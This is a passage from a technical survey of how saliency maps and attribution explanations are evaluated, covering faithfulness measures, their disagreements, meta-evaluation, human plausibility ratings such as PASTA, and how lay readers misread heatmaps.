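| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For the second map, keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing them leaves features 1 and 4 with a score of 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. Each map is best on one measure. The network is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

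In the dog network, the patches' contributions add up, so removing the top patches lowers the score by exactly what they contribute on their own. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness therefore always agree, but infidelity can disagree with both. The map (4, 2.6, 2.4, 0) has a better infidelity than (100, 2, 3, 0), 0.18 against 2,304, but a worse comprehensiveness, 6 against 7, because it ranks the body above the grass.

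### The choices inside a faithfulness measure

According to Shanklin and colleagues, every measure of this kind involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the network counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

faithfulness of e = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, ν determines the comparisons, ℓ assesses the network's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the assessments, usually by taking the mean. They rewrote eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations:

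| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | the score drops by the predicted amount | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | larger drops where summed relevance is larger | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | top features removed | the score falls | single comparison |
| AOPC | more and more top features removed | the score falls | mean |
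| Prediction gap, important features | more and more top features altered | the score changes either way | mean |
| Sufficiency | only top features kept | the score stays high | single comparison |
| Insertion | more and more top features restored | the score is high | mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | all but the top features altered | the score hardly changes | mean |

In the table, for instance, AOPC and the prediction gap disagree about a feature that counts against the decision. Removing the feature raises the score, which lowers the AOPC of a map that ranks the feature first but improves the map's prediction gap. ROAR doesn't fit into the table because it retrains the network.

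Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures share a single idea of faithfulness that is too incomplete to settle these choices. Readers can interpret the same heatmap in several ways. If it highlights the head and the grass, a reader may conclude that the network needed both, that the two would have been enough, or that the grass mattered three quarters as much as the head. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading, sufficiency the second and infidelity the third. One has to decide what readers should learn from the map before choosing a measure.

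This does not explain every disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the baseline value is part of what a map means or a source of measurement error. Its effect can be large, as Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed with a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. They compared three attribution methods on three versions of AOPC, in all of which a higher value is better:

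| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced with likely words | Unimportant words replaced with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Leave-one-out computes a word's relevance by deleting it, Marg by replacing it with likely alternatives, and HEDGE by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. Each method scores best when the test alters the text in the same way as the method. Ju and colleagues go too far in arguing that such tests only measure how similar two attribution methods are, and that nobody should use them to rank methods. A test that alters the text in the same way as a method is a fair test of what that method's heatmap describes. But their result does mean that nobody can call one of these methods the most faithful without saying how the test removes words.

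### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. These must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered, so the notice has to be faithful to the scoring model. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to examine how far a practical setting can determine the choices made in defining a measure.

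Shanklin and colleagues analyze a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, selecting factors this way is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation.

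A notice explains why the creditor refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference applicant who only just qualifies. The official interpretation of the rules gives one example that uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score and another that uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the threshold but don't require it. The bank's researchers also allow for such a reference, though their own illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

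The setting does not settle what to do when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5:

| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
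| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the figure for credit use were a mistake in the records, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the improvement in the last column doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule for such cases.

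### Checks borrowed from psychological testing

Nobody knows the true relevance map of an ordinary trained network, so researchers can't directly check whether a measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. They can check whether it is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and a measure that is not reliable can't be valid. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed such checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. They treated each image as a rater who scores several attribution methods. If the measure is reliable, most images should put the methods in the same order. Krippendorff's alpha expresses this agreement:

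α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means that all images give the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network, on a network that classifies small photographs. They used α to measure how consistently each measure ranked the methods from image to image. The highest α for AOPC was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, and to 0.22 when the removed pixels were replaced with random colours instead of the average colour. For the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the drop in the network's output when that pixel was removed, α was never above 0.18.

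Low agreement may mean that the measure is flawed, or that one method really is more faithful on some images and another on others. In either case, the method with the best average may not be the best for the image a reader has to judge. Published comparisons usually report only the averages.

Another check is whether different measures of faithfulness agree. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, the score should fall slowly, so a low AOPC is good. The edge detector was one of the two best methods on this measure. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low relevance to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. They also compared the two removal orders across images. For SHAP maps, the drops in score under the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.77, although a large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are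 removed first and bad when the least relevant are. This could happen if the score falls easily for some images whichever pixels are removed, in which case AOPC partly measures the image. Fresz and colleagues later adapted two of these reliability checks for their work on image explanations.

### Fourteen measures and three dummy maps

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 measures on a larger scale. They applied them to nine attribution methods and three dummy methods that ignore the network: random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 large photographs with two networks and 2,000 small photographs with a third. To compare two measures, they computed Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order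 minus the share they put in opposite orders. They considered two measures potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9, meaning that at least 95% of the pairs were in the same order.

| Pair of measures | Large photographs, ResNet-50 | Large photographs, VGG-16 | Small photographs, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index and entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
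| Randomising the weights and changing the class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Computing both the Gini index and entropy therefore gives almost no more information than computing one of them. Among the measures of faithfulness, no pair had a significant correlation in all three settings. Two versions of the correlation between relevance and drop came closest, with τ values of 0.82 and 0.73 on the large photographs.

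The same faithfulness measure could also give different rankings depending on how removed pixels were filled. Stassin and colleagues filled them with black, white or one of two kinds of random value and compared the resulting rankings. Selectivity, which removes whole patches, gave similar rankings each time, with a τ above 0.85. For the other measures, τ was always below 0.9, and for pixel flipping (the deletion measure) it was sometimes below 0.2.

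The dummy maps can reveal a bad measure even when the true map is unknown. The score a sound measure should give them depends on the property it tests. The blob never changes, so it should score best on stability, and it did on max-sensitivity and average sensitivity. However, the edge detector was among the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate, although adding noise to a picture changes its edges. Random noise scored well when the researchers randomised the network's weights, because the noise is different every time.

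All three dummies should come last on faithfulness, but no measure consistently ranked them there. Pixel flipping and selectivity ranked random noise highly with ResNet-50, and one measure ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on another. The failure with random noise is more serious. Objects are often in the middle of a photograph, so a central blob may happen to be closer to the truth than a poor heatmap. Random noise doesn't benefit from this, but removing scattered pixels produces an unfamiliar speckled picture, which may be enough to make the network's score drop sharply.

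More recent results are less discouraging. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on networks that read scanned documents, using 17 measures and eight datasets. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two other measures of faithfulness ranked the methods in similar orders. The researchers summed relevance over whole words and image patches for every method before scoring the maps, and they used the same baseline values for the maps and the measures. Some of the disagreement in earlier studies may therefore come from comparing maps of different forms and using mismatched baseline values. Averaging ranks over many datasets and networks would also hide disagreements on single inputs.

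Their way of choosing the baseline values is open to question. They replaced random parts of the test documents with different values and kept those that reduced the network's performance least, reasoning that any extra loss probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But values that leave some of the information in place would also reduce performance only a little. Their most faithful method overall was occlusion, which computes relevance by covering parts of the input and recording how much the network's output drops. Ju and colleagues would predict this result, because occlusion works much like the tests.

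### Testing measures with noise and disruption

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests measures by changing the input or the network's weights. A change is minor if the network keeps its prediction and disruptive if the prediction changes. After a minor change, a good measure should give similar values and rank the attribution methods in the same order. After a disruptive change, its values should be clearly different and worse. The method, MetaQuantus, scores a measure from 0 to 1 on each of these four requirements and takes the mean, called meta-consistency.

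On large photographs, no measure came close to 1. Pixel flipping had the highest value in the table (0.698), followed by the weight randomisation test (0.697), the Gini index (0.636), max-sensitivity (0.610), mass accuracy (0.580), the pointing game (0.537) and faithfulness correlation (0.480). After minor changes, about 71% of the ranks stayed the same for pixel flipping. Only about a third did for faithfulness correlation, which is about what random rankings of the three attribution methods would give.

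Part of the distance from 1 is expected, because the requirement of similar values after a minor change is scored with the average p-value of a statistical test. If small changes only move a measure's values up and down at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A measure that met the other three requirements perfectly would then have a meta-consistency of about 0.875.

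A high value also doesn't show that a measure is valid, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge for all tests of reliability. Suppose a measure were just the network's confidence in its original answer, regardless of the heatmap. It would hardly move after a minor change and would fall after a disruptive one, and every attribution method would get the same score. It would do very well on the test while containing no information about the heatmap. Testing validity requires a network whose workings are known, such as the hand-built one that counts colours.

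### What Quantus standardises

Stassin and colleagues and Hedström and colleagues both used Quantus, a free software library for evaluating explanations. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes it as one of the most comprehensive, with more than 30 measures. Quantus sorts these measures into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axioms. Its shared code removes differences that arise when every laboratory writes its own version of a formula.

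Users still have to make many of the decisions that change the results. Stassin and colleagues had to choose the baseline value, the number of removal steps (224 for large photographs) and the size of the patches (14 by 14 pixels). They limited the stability measures to ten random samples per image to reduce computation, but average sensitivity for one attribution method still took about 22 hours to compute with five jobs running in parallel.

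They also had to change monotonicity, which tests whether the network's score rises with every feature added. The measure originally returned only true or false, and almost every map failed, so they reported the percentage of steps at which the score rose instead. Saifullah and colleagues kept the original version, got zero most of the time and judged the measure unsuitable. "Monotonicity" can therefore refer to different calculations in different papers, so the names of the library and the measure are not enough to reproduce a result.

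### One number or a profile

With so many measures, it is tempting to combine them into one number. The first obstacle is that they have different scales. AOPC for the dog photograph can range from 3.2 for the worst order of patches to 5.8 for the best, while mass accuracy ranges from 0 to 1. One could divide AOPC by its highest possible value, or rescale it so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. Both are reasonable, but they lead to different winners:

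| Measures averaged with equal weight | Map A (true) | Map B (false) |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC divided by its maximum, mass accuracy | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| AOPC rescaled from worst to best, mass accuracy | 0.833 | 0.791 |
| AOPC rescaled from worst to best, mass accuracy, Gini index | 0.676 | 0.684 |

Changing the weights can also reverse the result. Map A wins only if faithfulness counts for more than about 62% of the total with the first scaling, or 42% with the second. Adding a measure also changes the weights, and in the last row the Gini index puts the false map ahead. Adding entropy as well would count compactness twice.

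Saifullah and colleagues averaged ranks, which avoids the problem of scale but discards the size of each difference. They therefore also tested which differences were statistically significant, and many were not. Maps A and B tie on average rank if one uses AOPC and mass accuracy, even though B's complete omission of the grass is a fault and A's lower concentration isn't. Averaging lets a map's high concentration offset its errors.

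In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) found similar reversals among systems that answer questions and cite sentences as their explanation. One system ranked fourth among the ten real systems on the official score but last on a score for how well answers and explanations fit together. They recommend grouping systems into Pareto fronts and reporting several scores without averaging them. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This grouping doesn't require weighting the scores or putting them on a common scale.

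Schuff and colleagues acknowledge some of the method's limits. With many scores and few systems, almost every system ends up on the first front, and a developer can get there by doing well on a single score. When Schuff and colleagues used five kinds of human rating plus response time, 8 of 15 systems were on the first front, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences. Maps A and B would both be on the first front. For readers who have to judge a network's decision, it makes more sense to require a minimum level of faithfulness first and compare other properties only among the maps that reach it.

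A profile at least keeps such a failure visible. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several different measures and report where they disagree. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a card for medical AI with separate entries for consistency under small changes, overlap with the correct region, faithfulness and usefulness. The card also states the intended users, the task and known cases of failure.

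Lago and colleagues tried the card on two heatmap methods and a network that looks for lesions in 150 artificial mammograms. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image, even where the network's accuracy stayed the same. One method, Ablation CAM, matched the location of the lesions much better than the other, Eigen CAM. They evaluated the first three entries on the card but did not test whether the heatmaps helped anyone read a mammogram.

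## Plausibility as rated by people

Plausibility is how convincing people find a map, so it depends on human judgement, whereas a computer can calculate nearly all the measures described so far. Jacovi and Goldberg separated plausibility from faithfulness in 2020 and, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), stressed that an explanation can have either property without the other.

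A heatmap can convince people for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Someone looking at the photograph already knows that it shows a dog. If the heatmap marks the head and the body, it matches the reasons they would give for calling it a dog, and they have nothing else to compare it with. Map B would therefore look more convincing than map A, although map B is false.

### Mean opinion scores

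The simplest way to measure plausibility is to ask for a rating. Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, borrowed a measure that engineers use for the quality of sound and television pictures. Each participant j gives the heatmap for image i and attribution method k a rating o from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the mean opinion score is the average over all N participants:

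MOSᵢₖ = 1/N × Σⱼ oᵢⱼₖ

Thirty-one people aged 18 to 29 rated 900 heatmaps, made by applying three methods to 300 photographs distorted by noise, blur or a change in brightness. The rating took each person more than five hours. Alongside each map, the screen showed the correct class and the network's answer. Participants had to treat a map as good if it marked the object when the network was right, or something else when the network was wrong.

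This rule assumes that a correct answer comes from the object. It would favour map B over map A, and would penalise an accurate map of a network that relied on a husky's ears and misclassified the dog as a wolf.

The rule may explain part of the results. When the network was right, MLFEM, which looks for unusually strong activations in all the scanning layers, had the highest average rating (3.24, against 2.92 for Grad-CAM). When the network was wrong, Grad-CAM had the highest (2.09) and MLFEM the lowest (1.93). A method that always marked the most striking object, whatever the network did, would show the same pattern.

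Yu and colleagues also found that the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the insertion area and 0.44 with the deletion area. They interpreted both as limited agreement, but a lower deletion area is better, so the second figure, taken literally, means that people tended to give higher ratings to maps that did worse on deletion. Both areas tend to be larger when the network is confident, and the ratings were higher when it was right. The correlations may therefore reflect differences between the images more than differences between the maps.

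### The PASTA ratings

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (AAAI 2026), presents PASTA, the largest collection of such ratings. It covers seven networks, 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images from four datasets. Fourteen of the methods produce heatmaps, and the other six produce lists of weighted concepts, such as "muzzle" or "wheel". Twenty-four annotators gave 633,000 ratings on a five-point scale, with five people answering six questions about each of about 21,100 explanations.

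The annotators were between 19 and 37 years old and all lived in India. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained them in deep learning and explanation methods and held weekly meetings to clear up confusion, so they knew more than most lay readers. The table paraphrases the questions and gives the rank correlation between the ratings of heatmaps and their faithfulness under ROAD, the test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours:

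| Question | Correlation with ROAD |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the explanation match how I would explain the predicted class? | −0.05 |
| 2. Can the explanation be trusted overall? | −0.04 |
| 3. Is it easy to understand? | 0.00 |
| 4. Could many people understand it, whatever their background? | −0.01 |
| 5. How much does it change after a light alteration of the image that leaves the prediction the same? | 0.00 |
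| 6. How much does it change after a strong alteration that changes the prediction? | 0.06 |

Annotators preferred heatmaps to concept lists on the first five questions. Kazmierczak and colleagues leave the cause of this preference open but suggest that heatmaps may take less mental effort. On the sixth question, where a large change is desirable, concept lists did better, perhaps because a heatmap laid over a photograph makes changes harder to notice. The networks also differed, since the concept lists came from networks built to decide using concepts, while nearly all the heatmaps explained ordinary ones.

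The average rating was 2.83 for the first question and 2.82 for the second, and the answers were closely related. The annotators saw only the image, the prediction and the explanation, so they had little to base their trust on except agreement with their own view. They gave higher ratings for ease of understanding (3.46) and for being understandable to many people (3.44). For example, a heatmap that marks a dog to explain the answer "cat" is easy to understand, but few people would accept it as a reason.

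All the correlations with ROAD are negligible. Kazmierczak and colleagues repeated the comparison with black patches and two kinds of noise as the filling, and the highest correlation with any question was 0.11, or about 1% of the variation in the ratings. ROAD is an imperfect test, and pooling maps from several networks could hide a closer relationship within one of them. Still, the weak correlations are unsurprising because the annotators could not see what the networks used.

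Stability mattered more to the annotators. Maps that changed a lot when noise was added to the image received lower ratings on the first question (rank correlation −0.33), although that question doesn't mention stability and the annotators saw no noisy copies while answering it. They also slightly preferred maps with relevance spread over more of the image. The Gini index had a correlation of −0.13 with ratings on the first question and −0.08 with ratings for ease of understanding. These ratings don't support the assumption that compact maps are easier to read.

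Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether annotators simply rate explanations higher when they match their own reasons. They asked 15 annotators to describe what made an image recognisable and to draw boxes around the parts that helped. Concept lists worded more like the annotators' own descriptions received somewhat higher ratings. The result was less clear for heatmaps, whose ratings were related to total relevance, relevance outside the boxes and entropy, but not to relevance inside the boxes. People may therefore respond to the general look of a heatmap as much as to whether it marks the parts they would have chosen.

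### Predicting the ratings

Collecting ratings is slow, so Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model to predict them. A vision-language model, which represents pictures and text in the same numerical form, converts the photograph with its heatmap into a list of numbers. A small network then combines this list with the predicted class and outputs a rating, called the PASTA-score. The researchers trained the network to predict the most common of the five annotators' ratings and tested it on images and explanation methods that were not in the training data.

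On the first question, the best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' most common rating, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator. The annotator's figure is inflated because their own rating is one of the five, but the model is clearly far from replacing people. On ease of understanding, the correlations were 0.25 for the model and 0.72 for a single annotator.

A better predictor would still not measure faithfulness, because its only inputs are the image, the map and the predicted class. If two networks both predict "dog" for the same image, map B gets the same PASTA-score for both, even if it faithfully explains only one of them.

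### Optimising a map for approval

Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the score to change the maps themselves. RISE weights each of its random masks by the network's class score for what remains visible. They replaced this weight with a mixture:

weight of a mask = λ × PASTA-score + (1 − λ) × class score

With λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE. With λ = 1 the network's response to the masks no longer counts, and the map depends only on predicted approval. They give figures for two images, one that the network labelled as a home or hotel and one that it labelled as Renaissance architecture:

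| Image | λ | PASTA-score | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| Home or hotel | 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| Home or hotel | 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |
| Renaissance | 0 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| Renaissance | 0.7 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| Renaissance | 1 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

For the home or hotel image, optimising for approval alone raised the predicted rating by 0.19 points and cut the faithfulness correlation by two thirds. The resulting map marked invented regions and left out others. For the second image, faithfulness hardly changed. Kazmierczak and colleagues also noticed that the PASTA-score favours large highlighted areas.

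As expected, the map became less faithful when it ignored the network, but the more important result is that its score went up. Someone who judged the maps by predicted approval would have preferred the invented one, and could not have told from the score that it was invented. Two images are too few to show how often this happens. No annotators rated the new maps, so part of the gain may come from errors in the predictor that real people would not share. But real annotators also lack the information to notice an invented region if it lies somewhere sensible.

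Mixing the two goals looks safer. With λ = 0.7, the predicted ratings rose slightly, while faithfulness fell a little for one image and rose a little for the other. In another experiment, Kazmierczak and colleagues computed maps with many methods and chose the map with the highest PASTA-score for each image. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. They conclude that one can make explanations more appealing without losing faithfulness, but both correlations are so close to zero that the maps had little faithfulness to begin with.

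### Regions that people mark

Researchers can record which parts of an image people consider important and compare the computed map with those parts, instead of asking for ratings. The human map only has to be made once and can be used to evaluate any number of methods. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten online workers per image to outline the areas that explain the object. Adding up the outlines gives a graded map in which an animal's face usually has more weight than its back, whereas an object mask weights all of the animal's pixels equally.

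They tested this standard on Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Another 200 workers rated from 1 to 10 how well the AI was explaining the object. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the Grad-CAM maps' closeness to the human maps and at 0.27 with their closeness to the object masks. Closeness to the human maps therefore predicted the ratings better, but still not well.

Mohseni and colleagues also removed everything outside the object from the human maps, to correct for shaky outlines. A heatmap therefore never gets credit for marking the background, even if all ten workers had outlined the grass. They intended the human maps for judging whether an explanation is reasonable, and assumed that the explanation was already faithful.

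Workers rated smooth Grad-CAM maps higher than blocky LIME maps, and closeness to the human maps did not explain the difference. Mohseni and colleagues also infer that workers were stricter about heatmaps that missed part of the animal than about heatmaps that marked the background, because the line relating errors to ratings had a slope of −0.31 for missed parts and −0.12 for marked background. This evidence is indirect, since the two slopes come from different groups of images. If the bias is real, it is a problem for people who want to judge a network, because a marked background is often a sign that the network has learned a shortcut.

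Eye tracking shows where people look without relying on them to know which areas they find important. But Müller, Thoß and colleagues point out in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at striking but irrelevant details. They also give three reasons why a computed map may differ from a human one: the network may use unsuitable areas, the attribution method may misidentify the areas the network used, or people may be wrong about which areas matter. Similarity alone can't show which reason applies, so they and others tested whether people can recognise an image from the areas that a map selects.

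### Recognition from the most relevant parts

Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, turned this test into a game. Each round began with an almost black image. More pixels appeared every four seconds, starting with the most relevant, and the player had a minute to type the object's name. The procedure resembles the insertion measure, with a person in place of the network.

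Seventy-six people registered and played 3,836 rounds with 102 images from 17 classes. The order of the pixels came from layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion, ProtoPNet (a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples) or human maps. These maps came from an earlier game in which players uncovered the parts of an image that would help a network recognise it.

| Source of the order | Images recognised | Average pixels shown |
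|---|---|---|
| Human maps | 81% | 3,007 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

ProtoPNet had an advantage because its rounds could uncover up to a sixth of the image, while those of the other two methods often stopped at a tenth. The computed maps had little in common with the human ones. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation usually had a weak positive rank correlation with the human maps, and those from the other two methods often had none or a slightly negative one. Quite different parts of a photograph can therefore be enough to recognize what it shows, and a map that differs from the human map may still make sense to people.

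Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods explain about as well as people do, but the game shows only that the selected pixels contain enough of the object for players to recognise it. The study had no control condition, such as uncovering pixels from the centre outwards, which might also have worked well on photographs of single objects. A faithful map can even score badly in the game. If a network recognised dogs only by the lawn, such a map would uncover only grass, and players would fail to recognise the dog. Dawoud and colleagues also warn that showing only the top 10 to 15% of the pixels may hide evidence that a network relies on such a shortcut.

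Müller and colleagues showed the same image parts to people and to the network. They left only 5% visible in each of 60 photographs of objects, rooms and landscapes. They chose this 5% in four ways: from the eye movements of 25 earlier participants, from areas those participants had drawn, from Grad-CAM, and from XRAI, which combines integrated gradients with a division of the image into regions. In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a word such as "lighthouse" and then decided whether the visible part matched it. When it did not match, the part came from a similar class, such as "windmill". In a third experiment, 32 people rated from 1 to 10 how well each part showed its class. The network's answer counted as correct if the true class was among the five it ranked highest out of 365.

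| Images | Result | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | People's errors | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Objects | People's rating | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Objects | Network correct | 35% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Rooms | People's errors | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Rooms | People's rating | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Rooms | Network correct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
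| Landscapes | People's errors | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Landscapes | People's rating | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Landscapes | Network correct | 5% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

Which method people rated as more plausible depended on the images. Grad-CAM often showed the foot of a lighthouse and hid the top, but it did as well as the human selections for rooms, where it tended to pick the dishes on a dining table. XRAI picked chair seats and dark computer screens, which do little to identify the room. The ratings followed the error rates closely, so in this case asking people gave much the same result as testing them. But both measured whether people could recognise the scene, not whether they could judge the network.

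People and the network did not always agree. For objects, the network did better with the areas people had drawn than with those Grad-CAM and XRAI had picked out to explain its decisions. Either the drawings captured what the network used better than the two methods did, or a compact object on a black background is an easier input. The second explanation probably plays some part, because the gaze selections covered much the same content in scattered blobs and the network's success rate fell from 80% to 35%. For rooms, the most plausible map was not the one that best preserved the network's answer. The network needed larger parts of the image, and once these exceeded about a quarter of it, XRAI's selections worked best, although people had found XRAI's small selections the hardest to recognise.

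### Whether to reward plausibility

The main argument for rewarding plausibility is that a heatmap can't inform people if they can't understand it, even if it is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an extreme example, in which one network describes another network's internal activations in words and a third reconstructs the activations from the description. The description could become a code that allows perfect reconstruction but means nothing to a human reader. Müller and colleagues add that heatmaps that make no sense can lead people to distrust a network that performs well.

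The case against using people's ratings of plausibility is that an explanation method can earn approval by hiding a network's faults. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites Lipton's 2018 warning that explanations optimised to look plausible can obscure a flawed decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* makes the same point about language models, whose persuasive explanations can conceal that the models rely on a spurious correlation. People often look at explanations to find such faults.

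Improving plausibility does not automatically improve faithfulness. In the clothing experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues, one kind of training gave networks a better basis for their decisions by making them rely more on the clothing, but it could also make their heatmaps less faithful.

People's approval can help a developer choose between networks once the maps are known to be faithful, but it is a poor way to choose between maps of one network. Suppose a developer has a faithful method and two networks, the original one and one that computes 6·head + 3·body. The second network's true map is (6, 3, 0, 0), and people would probably prefer it to map A. Their preference is useful here because the second network has better grounds for its decision and would still recognise the dog on a beach. If the developer instead compares maps A and B of the original network, the same preference would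 lead the developer to choose the false map.

Approval can also help to choose between displays of the same map, such as two colour schemes, because the relevances stay the same. The third PASTA question, about ease of understanding, suits this purpose better than the first, though the annotators' answers to the two were closely related. Even when a map is faithful, people may approve of it too easily. The ratings collected by Mohseni and colleagues suggest that people overlook a marked background. If so, some will approve of map A because it marks the dog, without noticing that it also marks the grass.

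## How lay readers misread heatmaps

To judge a network from a heatmap, a reader has to tell from the colours which areas mattered, work out what the network responded to in those areas, and predict how it would respond to other photographs. Researchers have found that readers make mistakes at each step. Some mistakes come from errors in the map, but others happen even when the map is exactly right.

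### Reading importance from coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested only whether people can tell from a word's colour how important it was. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, as examples of a model judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each word had a red background, with a stronger red for more importance. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model. The shades were random, so a word's length and meaning were unrelated to its shade, and a worker who read only the colour would have ignored both.

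The researchers analysed about 7,400 ratings with a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each possible influence and allows for workers who generally give high ratings. Colour had by far the strongest influence, so the workers did read the map. Longer words also received higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because their coloured boxes are larger. Workers rated the same shade lower in a long sentence, or when other words in the sentence were darker. Ratings also rose over the 150 sentences, and workers may have saved the highest ratings at first in case more extreme examples followed.

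Workers gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the workers partly answered the easier question of which words they would have found important themselves. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why punctuation would matter.

This is probably the most harmful of the biases for someone judging a network. If a network really relied on full stops, that would be a fault worth finding, but a reader who corrects the map by common sense would overlook it. The worker had some reason for doubt, since a strange map may simply be wrong, and these maps were in fact meaningless. But a reader who discounts every surprising colour will miss faults in both the map and the network.

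Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 workers and relevances from integrated gradients instead of random shades. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then used sentences from Wikipedia and analysed the ratings of 64 people who saw random shades. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant influence in each experiment:

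| Property | English reviews | German fact-checking | Reviews, integrated gradients | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in the series of 150 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shade compared with other words | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |
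| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes | no |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no | not tested |

Word length was the only property that had an influence in every experiment. With so many properties tested, an influence that appears in a single experiment, such as that of a word's positive or negative meaning, may be a coincidence. The workers' comments are better evidence that people mix their own opinions into their reading of a heatmap, and Schuff and colleagues found similar comments in the German experiment.

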